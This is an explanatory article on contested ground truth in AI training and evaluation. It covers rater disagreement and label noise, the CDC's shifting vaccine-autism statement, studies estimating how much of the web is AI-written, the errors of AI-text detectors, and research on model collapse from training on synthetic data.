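# Contested Ground Truth in AI Training and Evaluation

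## What is ground truth, and how can it be contested?

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers or labels that a training or testing procedure treats as correct. To build a program that recognizes birds in photographs, developers collect photographs that people have labeled "bird" or "no bird". They train the program on some and test it on the rest to measure how often it errs. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need recorded answers too, but theirs also cover medicine, history and politics, where the recorded answer may be wrong and people may dispute it. A factual claim is a contested fact if a substantial party disputes its recorded answer, whether or not the evidence is settled.

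Researchers in remote sensing have used "ground truth" since the 1960s to mean measurements taken at ground level to check an aerial or satellite image (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026, *Position*). Machine learning researchers borrowed the term and use it more loosely. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) define it as "the assumed correct labels used to train and evaluate models". The word "assumed" is important because a training procedure cannot compare a label with the world, so it moves the model toward the label whether or not the label is true. Högberg and colleagues argue that no ground truth is a neutral measurement. Somebody chose the instruments, the categories and the people whose judgment counts, and other choices would have produced different labels.

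### Where ground truth enters an AI system

Most companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, published the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a corpus of up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), taken from crawled sources and a large collection of scientific PDFs. The ground truth at this stage is whatever word the writer put next. Nobody marks the sentences as true or false, so a false sentence is as valid a target as a true one. So is a sentence that an earlier model wrote, which is how training on machine output can lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or variety.

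After pretraining, developers let the model produce answers and reward the better ones. For mathematics and code, they often use a verifiable reward, which is based on an automatic check that compares the answer with an answer key or runs a test. Most other questions have no such check, so people or AI judges choose between two answers. Many developers then train a reward model on those choices to score further answers without a judge. The Olmo team also trained directly on pairs of stronger and weaker answers. In all these preference methods, the ground truth is somebody's choice, so it matters who makes it. Högberg and colleagues cite the 40 contractors whose preferences developers used to adjust GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. The developers described the group as "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" whom the adjusted model would affect.

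The third use of ground truth is in testing. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a dataset with one or more metrics and a way of combining the results. In an ordinary benchmark, each question has a correct answer fixed in advance, and these answers form the answer key. The largest Olmo model scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects, and 30.9 percent on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Both scores measure how often the model's answers matched the key, so if an entry in the key is wrong, a correct answer is marked as an error.

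Many chatbots also use retrieval, fetching documents when a user asks a question and basing their answers on them. Retrieval can supply newer information than the pretraining corpus, but people can still dispute whether the fetched pages are right. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 18 years of political claims, using verdicts from the fact-checking organization PolitiFact as the answer key. Web search improved the results only moderately, and the sources the models cited leaned strongly liberal. The scores measure agreement with PolitiFact, so only readers who trust its verdicts will take them as a measure of accuracy.

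The claim that childhood vaccines cause autism can pass through all of these stages. For years, according to Scientific American, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) webpage cited decades of research showing that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025 the agency replaced this with the position that nobody can rule out a link. A corpus with web pages from before and after the change may contain both versions, along with news reports about the change and arguments for either side. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict every sentence of this text.

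Suppose a rater compares two chatbot answers, one saying that vaccines do not cause autism and the other saying that the question is open. A rater who checked the CDC's page in October 2025 would have preferred the first answer, while one who checked in December might well have preferred the second. A rater who checked nothing would probably have had a weak opinion. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* summarizes polling from before the page changed, in which 63 percent of adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had been proven to cause autism. Fewer than 5 percent called the claim definitely true, but most chose "probably true" or "probably false". A reward model trained on such people's choices would reproduce their uncertainty about a question that research has answered.

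Researchers also test chatbots on vaccines. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a team asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five categories, including vaccines, in February 2025 and found about half the answers inaccurate or incomplete. If the team had used the CDC's position as the answer key for a question about autism, the same chatbot answer could have counted as correct in February and wrong in December.

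### Five situations that need different labels

People call a label "contested" in at least five different situations, and the remedy for one can do damage in another.

The simplest case is a settled fact that somebody recorded wrongly. If an answer key gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the correct label is still Canberra. A less obvious case comes from a catalog of fresh impact craters on Mars. The researchers counted a crater as fresh only if they had a picture of the spot without it and a later picture with it. Högberg and colleagues point out that some new craters were probably labeled "not fresh" only because no earlier picture existed. The correct label for those craters is "fresh", and a cataloger who cannot determine a crater's age should write "unknown". Benchmarks contain errors like these, and correcting them is uncontroversial.

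People may keep disputing a fact after the evidence has settled it. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, quoted in Pharmacy Times' *CDC's autism statement sparks new concerns over vaccine safety messaging* (2025), said that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, had found no link between vaccines and autism. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long promoted the opposite view. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for rising autism figures. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's own research program had by then run for more than a year without producing evidence of a link. The correct label for "Do vaccines cause autism?" is still "no", and a dataset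 can use a separate question to record that powerful people dispute this answer.

Somebody has to decide which facts are settled, and the disputing party will reject that decision as well. No procedure removes this judgment altogether, but it can rest on things outsiders can check, such as whether independent teams using different data reached the same result and what evidence the objectors have offered. On both counts, the vaccine question looks quite different from one that researchers have barely studied.

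When the evidence is unsettled, the correct label is "unknown", perhaps with a probability, but dataset makers often don't allow for it. A popular benchmark drawn from an Audubon Society field guide sorts mushrooms into "edible" and "poisonous". Its maker put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, which is sensible advice for foragers but records them as known to be poisonous. Högberg and colleagues note that the dataset no longer shows which entries these were. As a result, nobody can tell from the dataset whether a program that calls one of them edible is wrong.

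Some questions have several defensible answers because people define the terms differently or hold different values. When researchers trained a program to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, it reached 74 percent accuracy. A new program that sorted the same pixels into five coarser types reached 92 percent. A mission planner choosing a landing site might need either scheme, and neither is the only correct one. Labels for such questions should include the definition used along with the answer.

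Some questions depend on values, such as who should own the Kuril Islands. Russia controls the islands and Japan claims some of them, and both of those facts have a single correct label. The label for rightful ownership should instead set out the main positions and who holds them, because an answer key that named one country would grade models on their political preference. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from Mistral and DeepSeek sided with Russia, while the other models tested sided with Japan. Every model also changed its stance on at least one of the study's topics when the researchers reworded the question.

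Finally, a reference source may change its answer. *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (Michigan Public, 2025) reported that the CDC had reversed its position on vaccines and autism, although a large body of good research had long since debunked the link. KFF Health News reported that the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" stayed up with an asterisk. Senator Bill Cassidy had earlier said he had a promise that the agency would not remove such statements. A program that collected only headings would have missed the reversal. The agency had revised the page again by July 2026, but *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported that the page still described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not based on evidence.

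When a source can change its position, a correct label needs to specify the source and the date. "What is the CDC's position on vaccines and autism?" had one correct answer in October 2025 and has had others since. The answer to "Do vaccines cause autism?" stayed the same, because the agency had changed its text but the research had not changed. Sometimes a changed source is a good reason to change the answer key, such as when a country elects a new president or a large trial overturns the result of an older one. Whoever maintains the key therefore has to find out why the source changed before copying the new answer.

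### Random and systematic label noise

Label noise means errors in labels. It is random when the errors have no consistent direction, such as slips of attention, and systematic when they share a direction, such as errors that all favor one side of a dispute. The two types can produce the same error rate but behave very differently when developers collect more labels.

A numerical label from rater *i* can be written as *t + b + eᵢ*, where *t* is the true value, *b* is an error common to all raters and *eᵢ* is the rater's accidental error. If the accidental errors are independent and average zero, their mean over *n* raters shrinks toward zero, with a typical size proportional to 1/√*n*. The mean label therefore approaches *t + b*, so adding raters makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the common error.

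The same thing happens when raters vote on yes-or-no questions. The table gives the share of questions on which the majority is wrong for two hypothetical panels. Members of the first panel each err on 30 percent of questions, independently of one another. Members of the second all copy from one reference work, which is wrong on 30 percent of the questions, always in favor of the same side of a dispute.

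| Number of raters | Independent slips | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 30% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 30% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 30% |

Choosing a panel by how often its members agree can make the problem worse. Two members of the independent panel give the same answer on only 58 percent of questions (0.7² + 0.3²), while two members of the copying panel always agree. A developer who judged the panels by consistency would therefore choose the copying panel, whose errors voting cannot correct. Real panels fall between these extremes.

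AI judges appear to share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of this, since good models that agreed on a right answer would be marked wrong together. The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish such cases from errors the models actually share. When one model graded others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Adding more AI judges removes only the part of the error that they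 do not share.

### How one label per item came into question

For a long time, researchers who built datasets treated disagreement between raters as a defect. They measured how often raters agreed, adjusted for chance, and wrote longer instructions when agreement was low. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, criticized this practice using data from medical sentences, in which raters had to name the relation between two marked terms. All the raters agreed that the sentence "Antibiotics are the first line treatment for indications of typhus" expressed treatment. Another sentence described how people short of antibiotics used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Raters split between "treats" and "prevents", and their disagreement was informative because it showed that the sentence was vague.

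Experts did not settle such cases, agreeing with one another on only 30 percent of the sentences. Their overall accuracy was 79 percent, against 81 percent for a crowd of online workers. The experts also made a systematic error of their own by reading background knowledge into the sentences. For example, one sentence mentioned the physician who first identified the relationship between hemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked that one causes the other, which they knew to be true but the sentence does not state. The lay workers read more literally and did not mark it.

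Aroyo and Welty proposed keeping the full vote counts for each sentence. In their data, one sentence received 13 votes, all for a single relation, while another received 12 votes spread over five options. A majority vote would have given each sentence one label and hidden this difference. They also concluded that outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and closest to consensus. Their experiments do not support such a broad claim, because they asked people what sentences mean. The meaning of a sentence depends on how people read it in a way that whether antibiotics cure typhus does not.

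*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses "human label variation" to mean plausible differences between raters, which arise because an item is ambiguous, because people genuinely disagree or because several answers are right. The term excludes errors such as attention slips. In Plank's example, a single label makes sense for "What is the capital of Italy?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?" She also found that most papers proposing ways to learn from variation still tested their methods against single labels, and that telling errors from legitimate differences remained an unsolved problem. The choice of method for combining disagreeing labels depends heavily on that distinction.

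Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that common practice still treats disagreement as noise. Some of the discarded variation reflects knowledge. When students and community members labeled posts from vulnerable groups in Chicago, the students consistently saw less aggression than people who knew the community. They also give an economic reason for apparent consensus. On crowdwork platforms, workers who depart from the expected answer risk losing their pay, so they learn to give the label they think the client wants. Their agreement then reflects the client's expectations, and if those are mistaken, hiring more workers on the same terms will reproduce the mistake.

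## How much of the web is written by AI, and is it less accurate?

Much of the text in a pretraining corpus comes from the web. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing share of web text has been synthetic, meaning written wholly or largely by an AI model. Website owners rarely disclose this, so researchers estimate the share by running samples of pages through detectors, which are programs that predict from a text's wording whether an AI wrote it.

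### Pew's count of web pages

The broadest estimate comes from Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, which Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) published in August. They used Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month and supplies text for many training corpora. They drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 in all. Open Pangram, a detector that anyone can download for research, gave each page a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). They counted pages scoring 0.2 or more as showing signs of AI authorship, including pages that a person wrote and an AI then edited substantially.

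In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 percent of all pages showed such signs, compared with 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The first figure includes many pages older than ChatGPT. The second is based on far less data, because only 10 to 15 percent of pages, or 1,000 to 1,500 per snapshot, have a publication date in their code, and some of those predate ChatGPT.

The dated pages are also not a random subset, because news stories and blog posts usually carry a date, while homepages and product listings often don't. Given the two headline figures, dated and undated pages could have the same rate of AI use only if about 29 percent of the snapshot was newer than ChatGPT (0.10/0.35). If more of it was newer, recent undated pages must have a lower rate of AI use than recent dated ones.

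Growth has varied widely by type of site. The table shows the average share of pages with signs of AI authorship in each half-year.

| Snapshots from | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 1.09% | 0.83% | 0.57% | 0.41% |
| Late 2022 | 1.07% | 0.63% | 0.64% | 0.25% |
| Early 2024 | 3.76% | 2.00% | 1.70% | 1.42% |
| Early 2025 | 5.48% | 2.89% | 0.95% | 1.62% |
| Early 2026 | 9.35% | 4.59% | 1.03% | 0.76% |

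The .gov figures come from a few hundred pages per half-year. The 0.76 percent for early 2026 represents only about five pages, so the apparent decline since 2024 may well be due to chance.

### New sites and new articles

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that about 35 percent of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT. They drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive, another nonprofit collection, for August 2022 to May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph from one page per site through Pangram v3, a commercial detector from the company behind Open Pangram. The match with Pew's 35 percent is partly a coincidence, since Pew's figure covers pages dated from December 2022 to July 2026.

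Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives the highest estimate. Graphite, a marketing firm, selected 55,400 pages from Common Crawl that had a publication date, at least 100 words and code marking them as articles. It averaged the results of three detectors, including Pangram. A year after ChatGPT's release, AI had written most of the text in 35.9 percent of new articles. The share reached 49.6 percent in early 2025 and has stayed near 50 percent since. Graphite suspects that publishers stopped increasing their use of AI because AI-written articles do poorly in search results. Detectors may also be missing more text from newer models, which would also produce a plateau.

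Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the gap between Pew's and Graphite's figures to differences in their samples. Pew scored forums, homepages and category pages, where people seldom use AI, while Graphite scored only articles. Even Graphite's figure is far below a 2022 Europol estimate, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026.

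All three studies relied at least partly on Pangram, so a flaw in that detector could affect them all. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used a different detector, Binoculars, on 117,069 sites from Common Crawl. It scored 15 pages per site and counted only sites whose prose was mostly machine-written. The share was 2.0 percent among sites that first appeared in late 2022, 25.0 percent among those from early 2025, and 20.9 percent among those from early 2026, though the last figure is based on only 2,839 sites.

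| Study | What it counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages newer than ChatGPT | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New sites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New articles | Early 2026 | 49.9% |
| He and Govindan | New sites with mostly machine-written prose | Early 2026 | 20.9% |

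Part of the growth comes from sites trying to make money. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a paid service, behind 79.6 percent of the mostly machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample and 59.9 percent of the others. One advertising account collected the revenue from 18 sites with a combined total of more than 290,000 posts. Each site credited all its articles to a single fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. Some older sites have also changed. Among 34,172 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14 percent shifted markedly toward machine-like text, compared with about 1 percent when the researchers shuffled the dates.

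### How detectors err

Binoculars flags text that is unusually predictable to language models, so it produces false positives on texts the models have memorized. He and Govindan found that their system had flagged a site hosting the Bible. Very short texts are also difficult. Dolezal and colleagues found that, on samples of ten words or fewer, Binoculars caught 62 percent of the AI texts but also flagged 35 percent of the human ones.

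He and Govindan's system also makes the opposite error, missing AI text from newer models. After Wix overhauled its AI website builder in September 2026, they generated 67 sites with it, and their system caught none of these or of the sites they made with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They therefore treat their estimates of the AI-written share as lower bounds and suspect that newer models explain a dip in their figures from late 2025. Pangram, a detector trained on large collections of human and AI writing, correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a small follow-up test, half of them from the new Wix sites. Running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

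Pangram may miss more AI text on the open web than in tests on unedited model output. When Graphite tested it on articles that Graphite had generated with a model and left unedited, the miss rate averaged 1.4 percent. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested Pangram on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing low-quality AI text, and Pangram judged 31.4 percent of them to be human. Those are all misses if AI wrote all 105 articles, but nobody has confirmed that it did.

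Hardly anyone published AI text in 2021, yet Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of .com pages in Pew's snapshots from that time. Pangram 3.3, a more accurate commercial version, flagged very few pages from the same period, so most of the 1 percent were probably false positives. Open Pangram would therefore report about 1 percent even on a web with no AI text.

The floor provides a way to correct later figures. Suppose a detector catches a share *s* of AI pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones. If the true AI share is *p*, the detector flags a share *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all pages, so *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). For .com pages in early 2026, *q* is 9.35 percent and *f* is about 1.07 percent. If the detector caught every AI page, the true share would be 8.4 percent. If it missed 31.4 percent of them, the true share would be 12.3 percent. False positives matter more where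 AI text is rare. On .edu pages, the flagged share rose only from about 0.5 to 1 percent, so around half of the flagged pages may be false positives.

Detectors are also better at estimating totals than at judging single pages. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through both Open Pangram and Pangram 3.3, and the two agreed on 96 percent of them. But most pages are human-written, so two detectors that each flagged a small share of pages at random would still agree on most of them. The study's Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That implies chance alone would have produced about 90 percent agreement. The two detectors' totals were close, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had chosen the 0.2 threshold to make the totals similar.

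### What search engines and chatbots pick up

Synthetic text can mislead readers only if they find it. Graphite reports that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. But in He and Govindan's study of 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, the top ten results included at least one mostly machine-written site for 43.8 percent of the searches. Such sites ranked almost as high as others.

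Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four chatbots with web search 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. They collected the text of 19,154 pages that the chatbots cited, and the detector Pangram classified about 16 percent as AI-generated. The share was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT. These differences suggest that a company's choice of search system strongly affects how much AI-generated text its users see.

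### Is AI-written text less accurate?

In a survey by Dolezal and colleagues, 75.1 percent of American adults leaned toward agreeing that they encounter more false information as AI content spreads. The published shares for agreement, neutrality and disagreement add up to 110 percent, so at least one is wrong. The researchers then looked for this effect of AI content in their web samples and did not find it.

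The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, extract up to five checkable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics. Fifty online workers searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. Each month's error rate was the share of claims marked "refuted". The correlation between the monthly error rate and the amount of AI text was -0.19 (*p* = 0.27). Correlations range from -1 to 1, and one this weak would often arise by chance if the two were unrelated.

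The test was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Each worker checked five articles, so together they covered at most 250. If these were spread evenly over the study's 33 monthly samples, each month had fewer than eight articles and about 38 claims. Suppose that 5 percent of claims are false on human-written pages and 10 percent on AI-written pages. As the AI share rose from zero to 35 percent, the overall error rate would rise from 5 to 6.75 percent. With 38 claims a month, chance alone typically shifts the monthly rate by more than 3 percentage points. The expected correlation between AI share and error rate would be only about 0.14, but with 33 months of data it would have to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The study would therefore usually have missed a difference of this size.

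The way workers marked claims could also hide errors. Language models sometimes invent details, such as a quotation from an obscure official, and a worker who found no trace of the official would probably choose "not enough evidence", which did not count as an error. The test also could not detect pages that mislead by leaving something out. Comparing errors on AI and human pages directly would have been more informative than comparing months, but the study reports direct comparisons only for similarity and tone.

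The researchers did find a difference in similarity. They converted each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close pairs of pages were. Months with more AI text had more similar pages, with a correlation of 0.47 (*p* = 0.004). Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither causes the other, so comparing AI and human pages within the samples gives better evidence. AI pages were 33 percent more similar to one another than human pages were, although both scores were low (0.070 and 0.053).

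Similarity among AI-written pages matters for accuracy because models that share a mistake repeat it across many pages. This adds systematic label noise, which does not average out as more pages are added. Synthetic text could therefore do more damage than human text with the same error rate, and a count of refuted claims would not show this difference.

### From the web to a training corpus

Developers filter Common Crawl before training on it. *AICC* (2025) describes a typical sequence: remove exact duplicates, keep pages in the desired language, apply rules about text quality, block listed sites and keywords, and remove near-duplicates. In He and Govindan's sample of 50 million pages, 27.1 percent remained after checks for language, length and quality. Removing pages that mostly repeated others from the same site left 20.7 percent.

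The quality rules came from Dolma, an open training corpus. All the machine-written sites that He and Govindan found were among the pages that passed. Rules of this kind reject repetitive text, fragments and long lists, but AI models write fluent paragraphs, so filtering could leave a corpus with a higher share of synthetic text than the raw crawl. Filtering also does little for accuracy because, as *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) points out, surface-quality filters do not check whether the content is correct.

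The age of the data may matter more. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) used web text from before 2023, which it says probably contains little AI-generated text, but it predicts that the share in Common Crawl will rise. A corpus that combines many years of snapshots will have a smaller share of AI-generated text than the newest snapshot alone. Developers also add books, code and scientific papers, and they may use some websites more heavily than others. The web studies count pages, articles or sites, but models train on words, so a corpus with 10 percent AI-generated pages could have a much higher or lower share of AI-generated words.

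Common Crawl also misses part of the human-written web. Pew Research Center notes that it probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites are more likely than sites with misinformation to forbid AI crawlers. If developers respect those restrictions and do not license the articles, their corpora will lose some of the best human reporting even if the amount of synthetic text stays the same.

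## When does training on machine-written text make models worse?

Training on machine output can reduce a model's quality or variety, which is called model collapse. Researchers have produced it many times in experiments, usually by training each model only on its predecessor's output. They disagree about what happens when human text stays in the corpus and people keep writing more.

### How errors build up over generations

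In these experiments, a generation is one round in which researchers train a model, have it produce a dataset and train the next model on that dataset. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three sources of error in this process. Statistical approximation error arises because every sample is finite, so rare items may be missing by chance. Functional expressivity error arises when a type of model cannot represent the real data exactly. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks will predict many values in the gap between them. Functional approximation error arises when training stops at an imperfect fit although a better one exists. Because the next model is trained on the resulting dataset as ground truth, it learns these errors and adds its own.

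Finite sampling is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a researcher draws *n* numbers from a normal distribution and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Because they lie closer to that mean than to the true one, the fitted variance is, on average, only 1 − 1/*n* times the true variance. If the researcher repeats the procedure, each time drawing *n* numbers from the latest fitted distribution, the expected variance after *t* generations is (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* of the original, or 37 percent when *n* and *t* are both 100.

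A few runs keep a large variance and pull this average up, while a typical run ends with only about 13 percent of the original variance. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the average, but a typical run still keeps only about 36 percent. The mean also shifts randomly at each refit, and nothing pulls it back toward the true value.

The same thing happens to facts. Suppose 1 in 10,000 documents mentions a fact, and a model reproduces every fact exactly as often as it appeared in training. The probability that a fresh sample of 10,000 documents from this model lacks the fact is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or 37 percent. If the next model trains only on that sample, it cannot learn the fact, and no later generation will recover it. The table shows the probability that a fact has disappeared under full replacement.

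| Documents with the fact, per 10,000 | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The average number of copies does not change, so a one-document fact that survives ten generations appears in about six documents on average. Sampling affects true and false claims in the same way, so a rare mistake may also vanish or become several times more common than it was in the human text. A rare claim's frequency in a tenth-generation model's output would therefore be poor evidence of how many people originally made it.

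Real language models probably lose rare facts faster than this, because they often need to see a fact several times to learn it. Developers may also sample at a low temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words less often.

### The experiment in Nature

Model collapse became widely known through *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. They found that training indiscriminately on model output causes irreversible defects, in which rare cases from the original data (its "tails") disappear. They observed this in language models, a type of image-generating network and mixtures of normal distributions.

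For the language-model test, they further trained OPT-125M, a small model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. They measured perplexity on real text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely next words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that, in a 2023 version of the study, perplexity rose at first, then fell and leveled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. Later generations mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some passages that it would never have produced.

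The models clearly got worse, but only up to a point. Press coverage was more dramatic, with Scientific American warning in 2023 that even small quantities of AI text would eventually poison a model. That is a much stronger claim than saying a model degrades when it trains on its predecessor's output.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that existing data remains available after a model is trained. They compared two procedures. One replaced all earlier data with each new generation's output, and the other added that output to the original data and the output of every earlier generation.

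They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, starting each generation from scratch. When each generation's output replaced the earlier data, the loss on held-out stories rose with each generation, and faster at a low sampling temperature. When the output was added to the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell. An eighth-generation model trained on replaced data wrote of "Grandma's possibilitant", while models trained on accumulated data still produced coherent stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories. The test therefore shows what happens when models copy a fixed source, but that source had much less variety than human writing.

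The accumulated datasets were also larger, which could have explained the difference. The researchers therefore ran a third version with entirely synthetic data that grew at the same rate. These models still got worse, though more slowly.

Linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to noisy data points, shows why. In each generation, researchers use the current rule to produce new labels, add random noise to them, and fit the next rule. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after *t* generations the test error is *t* times that of the first model. With accumulation, the newest batch makes up 1/*i* of the data in generation *i*, so its noise moves the rule 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total error is therefore at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first model.

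| Procedure | Error after 10 generations, relative to the first model | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10 | 100 | None |
| Replace with ever-larger synthetic datasets | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Accumulate | At most 1.55 | At most 1.63 | At most 1.64 |

The Gaussian example behaves similarly. In the first version of *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved that when data accumulates and *n* = 100, the expected variance never falls below about 98 percent of the original. When new data replaces the old data instead, the expected variance drops to 37 percent after 100 generations and keeps falling.

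Even without human text, a developer can limit the damage by generating more data. If the size of the synthetic sample doubles with each generation, the random steps in the Gaussian's mean shrink so quickly that their total variance is at most twice that of the first step. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats such a sequence of models as a random walk and derives how large the samples must be to prevent collapse.

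A model can lose variety in its output even when its error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on celebrity faces, adding generated images to the earlier data instead of replacing it slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The later models still varied the main features of a face but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

### Training on a fixed budget

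Under accumulation, every new model trains on more data than the last. Kazdan and colleagues studied what happens when a developer cannot do this. The pool of human and synthetic data keeps growing, but each model trains on a random subset of constant size. If every generation adds as much text as the original human dataset contained, human text makes up half of the pool for the second model but only 5 percent for the twentieth.

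In one test, Kazdan and colleagues repeatedly trained Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. The loss on real examples rose more than with full accumulation and less than with replacement. They found the same order in four other settings, including TinyStories. The first version of the paper reported that the loss "apparently plateaus", which suggested that the damage would stop, but the version for the ICML conference in 2025 instead described "slow and gradual" degradation.

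Under a fixed budget, a model may miss a rare fact because its subset of the pool happened not to include the right document. Unlike under replacement, the document stays in the pool, so a later model can still learn from it. However, adding synthetic text to the pool makes each subset less likely to include the document.

The first version also found that a suitable amount of synthetic data lowered the loss on real examples when real data were scarce, but adding synthetic data raised the loss when real data were plentiful.

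### How one synthetic example in a thousand can matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They showed that as little as 1 synthetic example per 1,000 can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. For linear regression with *d* input features and *n* examples, where *n* is much larger than *d*, the test error is approximately

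σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

Here σ² is the amount of random noise in the labels, *p* is the synthetic share of the data, and *c*² is the squared distance between the rule behind the synthetic labels and the true rule. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Fitting a model to examples from both rules produces a weighted average of them, which lies a fraction *p* of the way from the true rule to the synthetic one. Its distance from the true rule is therefore *pc*, and squaring that gives *p*²*c*².

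The second term is small when *p* is small. With 1 synthetic example in 1,000, it is one millionth of *c*². If σ² and *c*² both equal 1, the two terms are equal only when the developer has a million examples per feature. With 10 percent synthetic data, they are equal at 100 examples per feature. The 1 in 1,000 figure is therefore an illustration, not a threshold. The 2024 preprint of *Strong Model Collapse* used 1 percent. Any fixed share above zero eventually stops the model from improving, but the level at which it stops depends heavily on the share.

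The result also depends on the assumptions that the dataset grows without limit while the synthetic share stays constant, and that the synthetic labels always deviate from the truth in the same way. More data cannot average out this systematic label noise. If the synthetic labels contained only random errors, *c* would be zero and the second term would disappear. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any training data from a distribution that deviates from the real one, so human-written pages that all repeat the same mistake would count too. The theorem is therefore mainly about consistent errors, whether people or machines made them.

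They also tested language models on another collection of simple stories, varying the share of synthetic text from 0 to 100 percent. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional training data. They expected this improvement to level off eventually, but did not observe that when the synthetic share was small. When trained only on synthetic text, larger models did better than small ones on smaller datasets, but worse once the dataset exceeded about 30 billion tokens.

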